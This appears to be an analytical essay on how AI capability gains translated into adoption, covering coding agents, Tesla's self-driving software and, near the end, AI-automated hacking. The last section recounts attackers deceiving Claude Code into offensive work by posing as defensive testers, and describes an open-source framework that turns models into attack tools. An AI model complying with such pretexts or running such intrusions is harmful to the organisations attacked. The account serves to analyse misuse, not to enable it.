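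Agent use arrived mainly through products other than the early frameworks, much as smartphones took over the uses General Magic had planned for. The frameworks accepted any model, as *The Agency Overhang* noted, so a better one could simply replace GPT-4. If having this software ready had mattered much, AutoGPT should have gained many users as models improved. Its GitHub stars show no such revival, though they are only an indirect sign of use. The frameworks may still have helped later agents in other ways, since they drew investment and people who tried them learned where agents fail.

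The other reading is that developers discarded most of the early frameworks and that AI relied on older tools instead. The two plug-ins Willison used every day relied on the web and on Python. Agents can also use the command line, where a programmer types instructions and reads the computer's replies as text, and test suites, which automatically check whether a program still works. Programmers had built all of these for themselves long before language models. MCP is newer, but its main purpose is to give agents access to existing software. Honeycomb, a service that engineers use to find faults in their systems, reports that agents using MCP now make nearly 20% of all interactive queries each month.

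The second reading describes the software better, though the first is right about the basic design. Agents still work in a loop of tool calls and results, but the elaborate instructions for planning around GPT-4's weaknesses became less useful as those weaknesses disappeared. Connectors and command lines last longer because better models need access to other software just as much as weaker ones do.

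The tools built specifically for AI in 2023 and 2024 did little to prepare for a sudden jump. Plug-ins closed before models could use them well, and most of MCP's growth came while models were already improving, so neither left a large stock of finished connections that a better model could use immediately. Programmers, however, already had files, command lines and test suites that AI could use before the first agent framework appeared.

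## Coding agents in 2025 and 2026

Before 2025, AI mostly helped programmers by suggesting the next few lines of code. A coding agent takes on a whole task, such as finding and fixing a bug, and returns a finished change. Anthropic released Claude Code at the end of February 2025, and OpenAI's Codex and Google's Jules followed around May. GitHub's Copilot and the code editor Cursor, which began as assistants, added agents the same year. Programmers' tools were already in place, so the main thing missing had been a model that could use them reliably.

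### What was already in place

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a website that displays dates wrongly. A version control system, usually Git, keeps every earlier version of the project's files, so the agent can undo its changes. The agent runs terminal commands to find the code that formats dates. If the fix needs an outside library, a package manager downloads it with one command. The agent edits the code and runs the project's automated tests. If a test fails, the error message goes into the next prompt and the agent tries again. When the tests pass, it saves the change as a commit, a labelled entry in the project's history. It may also open a pull request, a request for other programmers to review the change before it joins the main version.

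The agent still needs a program to run the loop, and some agents use the Model Context Protocol to reach other tools. But fitting an agent to a particular project takes little work, often just a single text file that explains how the project is organised and how to run its tests. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found that 52% of the projects with files for agents had only one such file, and that 22% had never changed theirs after adding it.

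Review is the part that still needs people's time. Programmers had a system for checking agents' work from the start, but they often did not use it. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), which reports on a daily index of agents' public work, sampled 268 agent pull requests accepted in the summer of 2026, excluding small personal projects. Someone other than the author had reviewed 44% of them.

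### Traces of agents on GitHub

Agents leave traces in the projects they work on. Claude Code names itself as co-author of a commit unless the user turns this off. Codex creates branches, or separate lines of work on the code, with names that start with "codex/". Robbes and colleagues compiled nearly 200 such traces for 63 agents and searched for them in 128,018 GitHub projects in February 2026. Each project had at least 10 stars, 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, and had been active in the three months before sampling.

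About 12.1% of the projects had files for agents, or a setting that kept such files private. Another 10.1% had no such files but did have commits or pull requests by agents. Together these give the low estimate of 22.2%.

The high estimate allows for agents that left no trace. Only 61% of the projects with agent files also had visible commits by agents. If the same is true of projects without agent files, the 12,951 found through commits alone are 61% of the real number:

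adopters without agent files = 12,951 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 21,200

Adding the 15,467 projects with files or settings brings the total to 28.7%. Robbes and colleagues call this a very rough approximation because nobody can check how many users hide all their traces. False positives are a smaller problem. The researchers inspected about 400 each of commits, files and pull requests by hand and found only nine clear mistakes.

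A project counts as an adopter after a single trace of an agent, even if its programmers tried one once and gave up. Among projects with agent files or settings and at least ten later commits, 18% had agent help on more than a fifth of their commits, and 27% showed no commits by agents.

### New projects and old ones

A second study, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), applied the same method in early April to 12,794 projects created after August 29, 2025. At least 72% showed traces of agents, compared with 26% of 127,670 older projects. Agents had helped with over a fifth of commits in 41% of the new projects with agent files, about twice the share among older ones.

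The researchers measured both groups in the same weeks, so the difference between 26% and 72% does not show growth over time. The new projects also differ from the older ones in other ways. Many of them build tools for AI agents, and they use Rust and TypeScript more and Java less. Their programmers could choose an agent on the first day, whereas programmers on a ten-year-old project have established habits.

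The selection rules probably raise the figure too. A new project had about seven months at most to reach 100 commits, and an agent makes that easier. If half of all new projects used agents, and those projects were twice as likely to reach 100 commits in time, two-thirds of the projects in the sample would use agents. The effect should be strongest among the youngest projects, which had only weeks to qualify. Agent files or settings were most common in those projects, at 72%, compared with 44% in projects about half a year old. That difference could also reflect rising use over the winter, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

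An undercount of agents' commits is also likely. The typical commit without an agent's signature added 10 lines of code in the older projects and 29 in the new ones. Robbes and colleagues think it implausible that people suddenly wrote so much more, and suspect that agents made many of the unsigned commits in the new projects.

The two studies looked at nearly the same older projects, so their estimates for that group form a short time series. The low estimate of adoption rose from 22.2% on February 21 to 26.5% in early April, a relative growth rate of about 13% a month. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) put adoption between 15% and 19% in mid-October 2025. Growth from then until February averaged about 10% a month.

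The pace of adoption varied around that average. In the first study's chart, the number of adopting projects rises fastest after May 2025, flattens somewhat from September to December, and turns sharply upward at the start of 2026. But a total can rise more steeply while its percentage growth stays the same, so testing for sudden diffusion requires counts of use.

### Did use jump?

Claude Code signed about 180,000 public GitHub commits in the week of September 29, 2025, or 0.65% of the total. In the week of March 16, 2026, it signed 2.6 million, or 4.5%, according to AI Focus' *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026). On February 5, 2026, *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026) put the share at 4%. That was double the share a month earlier, according to Amplifying's *Claude Code*.

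Amplifying's index counts pull requests that carry Claude Code's mark. There were 7,700 a week in September 2025, 18,800 in December, 514,000 in mid-August 2026 and 1.9 million in the week of November 23. The later part of this series is unreliable, for several reasons:

- The weekly count tripled between mid-August and late September and then barely changed in October. Over the same months, the count of signed commits rose only from 2.5 million to 3 million.
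- Amplifying's *Agent Trends* gives 11.5 million commits for a week in late October. The index's November edition gives 3 million for the week after.
- Between the November and December editions, Jules fell from 23,134 pull requests a week to 9, and Copilot's agent from 12,025 to 170. Amplifying describes Copilot's decline as real, but two products from different companies are unlikely to have vanished in the same month. A fault in the count seems more likely.
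- The December edition still describes Claude Code's rise since the previous December as "about a 20x climb in six months". Its own figures show a 100-fold rise in just under a year.

The last of these is still useful. The sentence was probably correct in an edition from about June. If so, there were roughly 376,000 pull requests a week at that time. The growth rates below use this estimate and the count from the August edition, but no later figures.

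| Measure | Period | Average growth per month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's share of public commits | Late September 2025 to early January 2026 | 42% |
| | Early January to early February | 100% |
| | Early February to mid-March | 9% |
| Pull requests marked by Claude Code | September to December 2025 | 35% |
| | December 2025 to about June 2026 | 65% |
| | About June to mid-August | 15% |
| Older projects with traces of any agent | Mid-October 2025 to late February 2026 | 10% |
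| | Late February to early April | 13% |

The share of commits fails the test because growth more than doubled in January but fell back within weeks. Claude Code's weekly commits then seem to have stopped growing for a while, since the index's mid-August count of 2.5 million was slightly lower than AI Focus's March count.

Pull requests come closer, with growth rising to 1.9 times its earlier rate and staying there for about six months. The index dates the early counts only to the month, so the true ratio could be above or below two. Robbes and colleagues note that Claude Code had no pull requests in its own workflow until September 29, 2025, so some of the autumn growth came from the new feature. Without that contribution, the later increase would look larger.

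Claude Code is a borderline case. Its use rose steeply in January and stayed at the new level, unlike the burst of attention to AutoGPT, which faded.

Growth looks steadier for coding agents as a whole, partly because some programmers switched from one to another. Codex had 82,000 pull requests a week in September 2025, more than ten times as many as Claude Code. Their combined total grew about 20% a month from then until mid-August 2026, compared with 47% for Claude Code alone. Claw Times (2026), citing The Information, reports that agents of all kinds opened about 4 million pull requests in September 2025 and 17 million in March 2026, which is growth of 27% a month. Neither series includes an earlier growth rate for comparison, so a break in the trend is still possible, but both show that counting only Claude Code's work exaggerates how fast programmers adopted agents.

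The uncertainty in the counts also affects forecasts. In February, O'Laughlin and colleagues expected Claude Code to write more than 20% of daily public commits by the end of 2026. If total public commits had stayed at their March level, the index's latest count of 3.8 million a week would be under 7% of them, while the late October count of 11.5 million would be almost exactly 20%.

### Organisations that switched overnight

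Narayanan and Kapoor expected organisations to adapt at different times, and the GitHub data fits this fairly well. By February 2026, ioBroker, a home-automation group, had agent files or settings in all 48 of its projects, while the software company HashiCorp had them in 2% of its 132. Between February and early April, the share of Nvidia's 107 older projects with such files or settings rose from 15.9% to 26.2%, while Google's share rose only from 9.9% to 10.5%.

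Aschenbrenner's boom would require the late starters to catch up at about the same time, once agents could finish whole assignments. Several companies, including Elastic and MongoDB, did begin adopting agents faster around the turn of the year, but most older projects still showed no trace of an agent in April. Public projects may be a poor guide to use inside companies, though. Robbes and colleagues expect it to be higher there, where employers pay for the subscriptions.

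### What caused the January jump

Better models are the most likely cause. Robbes and colleagues link the rise to models that appeared at the end of 2025 and were trained especially to use tools and work as agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. METR estimates that Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Inside Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, and the number of times they stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 a session. Opus 4.5 came out only in late November, so it probably added to an improvement that was already under way.

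Use of Codex also turned sharply upward in early 2026, which suggests a cause that several companies' models had in common. But Copilot kept growing at a steady pace, even though its users could also choose Anthropic's models. A better model was therefore probably not enough by itself, and programmers also had to prefer a product that let the model work through a whole task.

The holidays may have helped, because programmers had time to try an agent on their own projects. But Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, when use should have dropped as people went back to work if the holidays had been the main cause. According to Amplifying, Anthropic said in February that business subscriptions had quadrupled since the start of the year. People may have tried the agent over the break and then taken it to work, in which case the holidays triggered a change that better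 models had made possible.

Price is harder to rule out. Opus 4.5 cost a third as much per token, the unit of text that developers pay for, as the previous Opus model. The lower price and the better model arrived on the same day, so their effects cannot be separated in these figures. Low prices do not seem to have been necessary later. AI World reports that agents' share of code kept growing after companies cut their token subsidies around April 2026.

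Product changes explain less of the jump. The pull-request feature came three months earlier, and it cannot account for the rise in commits or subscriptions.

A change in how agents sign their work can look like a jump in use. Cursor signed almost no commits before February 2026 and then about a million a month, because it had introduced a new way of labelling them. Claude Code was already signing commits before January 2026. A GitHub search on October 20, 2025 found about 2.7 million commits with its signature, roughly as many as it would sign in a single week the following March. Paid subscriptions don't depend on signatures, so at least part of the jump was real.

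In terms of the earlier model, the integrations came first, and the last missing part was an AI model reliable enough to do work that programmers wanted to hand over. Use then rose within weeks, faster than it could have if every project had needed new connections. But the tools alone did not cause the jump, since they had already been available throughout the autumn, when use grew more slowly.

### More users, but slowly growing trust

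Anthropic's study of autonomy found that the longest stretches Claude Code worked without stopping kept growing smoothly through the release of Opus 4.5, which seems at first to contradict all this.

The study measures how long people let the agent work, while the GitHub counts measure how much it is used in total. A programmer can start using an agent in an afternoon, but learning when to leave it alone takes months. Suppose experienced users run 1,000 sessions a week. At the rates Anthropic measured, they let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 400 of them. If newcomers add another 1,000 sessions, 200 of those will run without approvals. The average falls from 40% to 30%, although nobody has become more cautious, while the number of unapproved sessions rises from 400 to 600. That number reaches 800 once the newcomers behave like the experienced users. A jump in users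 can therefore lead to a second, slower rise in autonomy.

The same effect can distort the figure for the longest stretches. Anthropic reports the 99.9th percentile, which one stretch in a thousand exceeds. If new users double the number of stretches and all of theirs are short, the reported figure falls to what used to be the 99.8th percentile. The longest stretches got somewhat shorter after mid-January, and Anthropic gives the growing user base as one possible reason. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, interprets the chart as showing a recovery with the release of Claude Opus 4.6. If so, a new model may have made a visible difference after all.

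Even the smooth part of the curve is weak evidence that better models had no sudden effect. A more capable model may finish the same job sooner, which shortens the stretch just as people give it harder work. The curve also describes rare sessions; the median stretch lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed.

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang". It contrasts METR's figure of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5 with the longest stretches of agent work in practice, which last about 42 minutes. But METR's figure is the time a person would need, while the 42 minutes is the time the agent spent, so the gap between them does not measure unused ability. Most requests may also be small. The better evidence is that Anthropic's employees stepped in less often while the agent succeeded more often, which suggests some of the earlier supervision had become unnecessary.

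Users can give an agent more freedom without watching it less closely. Experienced users of Claude Code had stopped approving every step and instead watched for problems, interrupting about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newer users. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

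### Why software came first

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls that agents made through Anthropic's public API in early 2026, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. These figures overstate software's lead because programming takes many tool calls per task. If each software task needed five times as many calls as any other task, software would account for half of all calls with only a sixth of the tasks.

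Programmers adopted agents early, and Anthropic thinks this is in large part because code is easy to check. Anyone can run a program to see whether it works, but checking a contract or a diagnosis may take as much expertise as producing it. Programmers can also undo a mistake before it reaches a customer, while a lawyer cannot take back a letter that an agent has sent. A connector can give an agent access to a law firm's documents, but it does not provide a way to test whether the agent's advice is correct.

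The figure of nearly half dates from February 2026, and agents have since taken on more kinds of work. Even within Claude Code, writing and data analysis grew from about 10% of sessions in October 2025 to 20% in April 2026, while fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The fastest-growing groups of users outside software worked in management, sales and law.

These users did not need to be programmers to get working code. In sessions that produced code, Anthropic could verify success, for example through passing tests, 34% of the time for people in software jobs and 29% of the time for everyone else. Knowledge of the subject mattered more. Across all sessions, the rate of verified success was 15% for novices at the task and 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. An accountant who knows which totals must match can therefore use a programmer's tools to automate accounts.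 This brings agents into other fields without new infrastructure, but only for work that a program can do and somebody can check.

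## Cars sold before their self-driving software

Unlike the makers of the tools that coding agents use, Tesla equipped its cars for an AI driver that did not exist yet. On October 19, 2016, it announced that every car it was building had the hardware needed for full self-driving. *All Tesla vehicles being produced now have full self-driving hardware* (Ferris, 2016) quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, as saying that the software still needed testing and approval but that "the foundation is laid".

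Tesla can update its cars over the internet, so a single release could in principle make millions of them driverless within days. Musk still expected this in October 2025, when he predicted a "shock wave", according to AlphaStreet's *Tesla Inc (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). In December 2026, customers still had to supervise the software in their own cars, and only Tesla's taxis drove without someone inside watching the road.

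### Hardware that proved inadequate

The 2016 Teslas had eight cameras, 12 ultrasonic sensors and a forward-facing radar. Tesla chose these parts before anyone knew what the finished software would need. Burgess (2016), in *All Tesla cars in production to now have full self-driving hardware*, expected that software in 2017. In 2019 Tesla introduced a stronger computer, Hardware 3, and offered it free to owners who had already paid for self-driving. A newer computer, AI4, followed in 2023. Tesla also began leaving out the radar in 2021 and the ultrasonic sensors in 2022, because its software had come to rely on cameras. The original design therefore had too little computing power and included sensors that the later software did not use.

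Hardware 3 was not enough either. In January 2025, Musk said on an earnings call that Tesla would have to replace that computer for owners who had bought the self-driving software (Fortune, 2025). That October, Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, told these owners, "We will definitely take care of you guys," according to Teslarati. A year later they still had no date for the replacement. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, reports that their question ranked fifth in shareholder votes, but Tesla skipped it and answered less popular ones. Tesla has given Hardware 3 cars "v14 lite", a reduced version of its newest software, which a driver must still supervise.

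Tesla has delivered more than 10 million cars. It delivered nearly 3 million of them between January 2025 and September 2026, when its newer computer, AI4, was standard. The total number of cars with AI4 is higher, because Tesla had been fitting it since 2023. Even these cars may need more than AI4, since nobody has yet shown that it is enough for unsupervised driving in customers' cars.

The older cars need new computers as well as a software update. If Tesla's workshops replaced 10,000 computers a week, a million cars would take almost two years. An installed base with the wrong hardware has to be upgraded one unit at a time, much like the 600 uses that each needed an integration built by hand.

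### How Tesla widened access to the supervised software

The software is now called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It steers, brakes and follows a route, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when it makes a mistake. Tesla gave the first version for city streets to a small group of owners in October 2020.

A year later, other buyers could apply, and Tesla used a "Safety Score" to decide who went first. The score depended on how often a driver braked hard, turned sharply, followed too closely or set off collision warnings. It also depended on how often Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, shut itself off because the driver had ignored its warnings. About 1,000 owners with perfect scores received the software first. Tesla then lowered the required score in steps, and in November 2022 it opened the software to every buyer in North America.

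This limited the harm from early versions, but it also made them look safer than they would be in general use. Suppose careful drivers catch 99% of the software's dangerous mistakes and average drivers catch 97%. With the same software, average drivers would then miss three times as many.

Tesla also releases each new version in waves, starting with employees and small groups of customers, so it can stop the release if something goes wrong. In October 2021 it withdrew version 10.3 within about a day because some cars gave false collision warnings or braked for no reason. It then filed a recall for 11,704 cars. In a software recall, the company notifies the regulator of the defect and sends out a corrected version, usually without owners having to bring their cars in.

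Later recalls were larger. One in February 2023 covered about 363,000 cars because their software might let them roll through a stop sign or go straight from a turn-only lane. Another that December covered about 2 million because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. An update can quickly correct or introduce a fault in all these cars.

### Did use of the supervised software jump?

Tesla's figures for active FSD customers include one-time buyers and monthly subscribers, but not free trials. The figures up to June 2026 come from Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) and *Q2 2026 Update* (2026). The September figure comes from 苏 (2026), *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, a Tencent News report on the third-quarter results.

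| End of | Active FSD customers (millions) | Average growth per month |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 0.85 | |
| June 2025 | 0.95 | 3.8% |
| September 2025 | 1.04 | 3.1% |
| December 2025 | 1.10 | 1.9% |
| March 2026 | 1.28 | 5.2% |
| June 2026 | 1.48 | 5.0% |
| September 2026 | 1.74 | 5.5% |

Growth rose at the start of 2026 and stayed higher for nine months. Whether it doubled depends on the baseline. The 2026 rate is 1.8 times the average for the previous nine months, but 2.1 times the average for the second half of 2025. This is a borderline case, like Claude Code, although the growth rates are far lower.

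Many new FSD customers were buying a car at the same time, so a sudden response from existing Tesla owners is probably not the main reason the number of customers rose. In North America, more than 55% of new Teslas came with an FSD subscription in the second quarter of 2026, and more than 75% did in the third. FSD customers were 12% of the fleet in late 2025, according to The Motley Fool's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), and a year later they equalled about 17% of all the cars Tesla had ever delivered. Most owners could get some version of the software by tapping a screen but had chosen not to pay for it.

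### Driverless taxis, a few at a time

Tesla's taxi service opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat to monitor it. A month earlier, Musk had said the service would probably have 1,000 cars "within a few months", according to InsideEVs. The first rides without a monitor began on January 22, 2026, in a single car, and a month later eight cars were operating without one.

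Texas began publishing its register of driverless vehicles in late May. Tesla had 42 and Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had 577, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026). On November 17, Tesla had 1,507 and Waymo had 1,321, according to IT之家's Chinese technology report *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026).

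Some of these cars may not carry passengers yet. Just over half were Cybercabs, two-seat taxis with no steering wheel or pedals. Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, reports that Cybercab registrations reached 1,107 on November 26, but that riders had logged only 518 Cybercabs. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, reports a count based partly on riders' sightings that put Tesla's whole fleet at just over 1,300 in early December.

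Distance is a better measure of use. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports that Tesla's cars had driven more than 380,000 miles without a monitor by July 22. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) covers the announcement that the total had passed a million by September 3. The total was close to 2 million at the end of that month. The fleet therefore averaged about 14,000 miles a day in late July and August and about 37,000 a day in September.

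Tesla's driverless taxis are best compared with those people could already use. In late October, Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles a week as Tesla across the country, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). If Tesla's unsupervised mileage was negligible six months earlier, its arrival added about two percentage points to the monthly growth of the two companies' combined mileage. Waymo's registered fleet in Texas grew by about 16% a month from May to November. If its national mileage grew at anything like that rate, Tesla did not come close to doubling the growth of driverless travel. Texas may be an exception, because the two companies' combined fleet there grew more than fourfold in under six months, but the register has no earlier figures to compare with that growth.

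Tesla added taxis to its own fleet but sent no update to make customers' cars driverless, so the jump Musk had predicted did not happen.

### Why the update did not come

Permits were a small obstacle in Texas. Until May 2026, companies could run driverless cars there without a state permit. When a new law required authorisation, Tesla certified its own cars as Level 4, meaning they drive themselves within set limits. It had earlier classed them as Level 2, which requires a supervising driver (The Next Web, *Tesla has 42 robotaxis in Texas. Waymo has 577*, 2026). Tesla could have run hundreds of driverless taxis in Austin in 2025 if it had trusted the software.

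Reliability was the more likely obstacle. *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后* (刘, 2026) reports that Musk was waiting for version 15 of the software before expanding the fleet. Tesla also named reliability as the key to expansion on its July earnings call, according to *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (StatementDog, 2026). Tesla now plans to bring version 15 to customers and expects their cars to drive unsupervised "somewhere around Q2 next year".

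A supervised car can make a mistake every few hundred miles and still be useful, because the driver corrects it. Without a driver, the same mistake may cause a crash. It also takes a great deal of driving to show that serious crashes are rare enough. If deaths occur independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is *e*<sup>−*rn*</sup>. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, a company needs this many miles without a death:

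*n* = ln(20) / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*

The death rate on American roads is roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, so a self-driving system would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. In early December Tesla announced that its taxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles, though Kothari notes that this may include supervised trips. Waymo had passed 200 million by August.

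If an update turned on self-driving in 3 million customers' cars and each drove 30 miles a day, they would cover 250 million miles in under three days. If the software were three times as dangerous as human drivers, the cars would kill about three people a day. A large installed base therefore makes a gradual start more important, and it makes the final step from a small fleet to every car hard to test in advance.

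Liability is another reason for caution, because a company that tells customers they need not watch the road would find it hard to blame them for failing to brake. Drivers who supervise FSD are responsible for the car, though not always alone. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which Autopilot was on, and ordered it to pay about $243 million.

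Permits matter more outside Texas and Florida, where most of Tesla's taxis operate. In the San Francisco Bay Area, the service still used safety drivers as of mid-2026. Nine EU countries had approved the supervised software by October 2026, and more than 100,000 people in Europe used it, but they still had to watch the road. The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has sent Tesla 21 requests about how it certified that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards. Tesla may deliver some Cybercabs to buyers by the end of 2026, but *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026) points out that the buyers will not be able to use them. Like General Magic, Tesla would then have a finished device whose main use is not available.

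### Waymo's slower start

Waymo fits its taxis with laser sensors as well as cameras, makes detailed maps of each city, and seeks whatever permission that city or state requires. It took ten years to drive its first 10 million miles and one year to drive the next 10 million. Waymo never tried to prepare millions of cars in advance, and each new area needs maps and vehicles, so it has no stock of idle cars that a better model could start driving overnight.

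Tesla expected to avoid much of this work, but its driverless service has spread in a similar way, one city at a time and with cars it operates itself. Musk used to call self-driving systems that depend on maps brittle, but Tesla is now making its own maps to fix problems with speed limits and parking, according to *Tesla now says it needs its own maps for FSD* (Lambert, 2026).

Taxis also depend on people and places outside the car. Wang Haojun, the finance chief of the Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai, told a newspaper that running costs include charging, insurance, maintenance, parking, ground crews and remote operators. Tesla would need to provide some of these for customers' cars too, if those cars carried passengers or got stuck with nobody able to drive. The cars already sold are therefore only part of the infrastructure that a robotaxi service would need.

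Tesla could still overtake Waymo quickly. If version 15 of its software is reliable enough and the AI4 computer in its cars is sufficient, Tesla could switch on unsupervised driving in more cars in a week than Waymo has built in its history. Slow growth so far doesn't rule out a later jump, because the software needed for it has not arrived.

### What the crash reports reveal

Since 2021 an NHTSA order has required companies to report certain crashes if an automated system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. For supervised systems such as FSD, the order now covers crashes in which somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist. For driverless cars it also covers minor crashes that cause at least $1,000 of damage. Companies must report the serious crashes within five days.

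These reports let the regulator monitor cars from every manufacturer without waiting for complaints. They show, for example, that Tesla's Austin taxis had 17 crashes between July 2025 and April 2026, all with a safety monitor on board. Two caused minor injuries, and one person went to hospital. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, reports eight crashes in the Cybercab's first two months of service.

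The order does not require companies to report how far their cars drove, so the reports alone cannot show whether driving is getting safer. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), written by a critic of Tesla, counts 950 crashes in which airbags deployed in the first nine months of 2026 in cars using Tesla's driver assistance, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. The number of FSD customers grew by only 67% over the year to September. But each customer may have driven more with the software on, and Tesla's reports show that a larger share of the driving was in cities, where it is harder. Outsiders cannot separate these explanations without mileage figures that only Tesla has.

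Companies can also withhold details. After a Tesla crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed a man, the company confirmed in a report that driver assistance had been on but redacted parts of the report, according to *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026).

### From cars to software agents

Agents need a similar jump in reliability to go from supervised to unsupervised work. Programmers adopted coding agents while the models still made mistakes, because they could read the result before using it. An agent that sends payments without review must be far more reliable, even if its tools and accounts have been ready for years. Developers who give a new agent to careful volunteers first should also expect worse results when everyone else gets it, as with the Safety Score.

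Inadequate hardware is a much smaller problem for agents. Tesla has to replace the computer inside each old car, but most agents run in data centres, where the developer can move every customer to better chips remotely.

Most of the legal limits are also specific to cars. A car has a registration number and drives on public roads, and a state can refuse to let it operate, whereas an agent needs no licence for most kinds of work. A serious crash leaves wreckage, injured people and usually a police report, but if an agent enters a wrong figure in a company's accounts, people outside the company may not notice. Agents could therefore spread much faster than driverless cars once they are reliable enough, and regulators would have less evidence if something went wrong.

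## Automated hacking tools and open models in 2026

Hacking software can fail most of the time and still be useful to a criminal, whereas a driverless car must avoid serious crashes for millions of miles. If an AI agent can break into one company in 20, running it against 200 companies gives about ten break-ins, and the failed attempts use little more than computing time.

In the autumn of 2026, several governments reported a rise in attacks by people using AI agents. The evidence suggests that the cause was more likely a ready-made agent framework than a newly capable model. The framework let people with little skill use models that were already good enough. A new model could also have caused the rise, since attackers had owned most of the other necessary tools for years.

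### What attackers already had

Companies pay security specialists to attack their systems so that they can fix weaknesses before criminals find them. The industry calls this penetration testing, or red teaming when the specialists imitate a real attacker. Specialists have written a lot of free software for this work. Some programs look for computers that anyone can reach over the internet and compare them with lists of known flaws, and others check whether an attacker could use a flaw. Criminals use the same programs. They can also buy stolen passwords on illegal markets, or access to networks that someone else has broken into.

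A language model can operate many of these programs by typing commands, as coding agents do. Success is often easy to check, for example by testing whether a password works. Before agent frameworks, a person had to read the results and decide what to try next, so skilled people's time limited how many targets a group could attack at once. An agent framework gives that job to a model. Defenders wanted this too. TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* describes a growing category of open-source frameworks that security teams use to test their own systems.

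### An espionage campaign in 2025

One group had already combined these parts a year earlier. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes an operation the company had detected in mid-September. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. They told the model it was doing defensive tests for a security company. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people made only four to six important decisions in each campaign.

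The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source testing tools, which it connected to the model through the Model Context Protocol. The model's results sometimes included passwords that did not work, so people had to check the results.

This campaign depended on a group skilled enough to build its own framework around Claude Code. It also depended on a closed model, which runs on its developer's computers, so Anthropic could see what the attackers were doing and close their accounts. By the autumn of 2026, attackers no longer needed a skilled group or a closed model.

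### The attacks of autumn 2026

ARTEX, an open-source program that can turn any large language model into a hacking tool, drew more attention than any other framework. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) dates its appearance on GitHub to August 2026, while ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) dates it to July. Attackers were using it by August. Its developer said on October 8 that criminals had abused the program, denied responsibility for their crimes and eventually took it down. By then other people had copies. In *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, Cox (2026) spoke to several who were still offering it to anyone.

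As of September 22, nobody had reported a rise in attacks to match the record rate at which software makers were fixing flaws, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). On November 24, officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote that they had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but gave no figures, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

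The FBI then warned on December 5 that such campaigns had been hitting government, law enforcement and other critical sectors worldwide since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) adds that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The FBI said that people still choose the targets and supervise the software, but not how many attacks it knew of.

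The few counts of attacks known to involve AI agents vary widely. ThreatRoundup reports that Switzerland has confirmed five, while the security company CrowdStrike linked one group using ARTEX to an October campaign against more than 200 organisations. That is about seven times as many organisations as the espionage group had targeted a year earlier.

Japan has the best numbers, although they cover all break-ins that exposed personal data, whether or not the attackers used AI. Companies in Japan must report these breaches within three to five days of discovering them. The figures below come from *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*, a summary by the country's privacy regulator, 個人情報保護委員会.

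| 2026 | Breach reports | Reports per day | Reports of leaks affecting over a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

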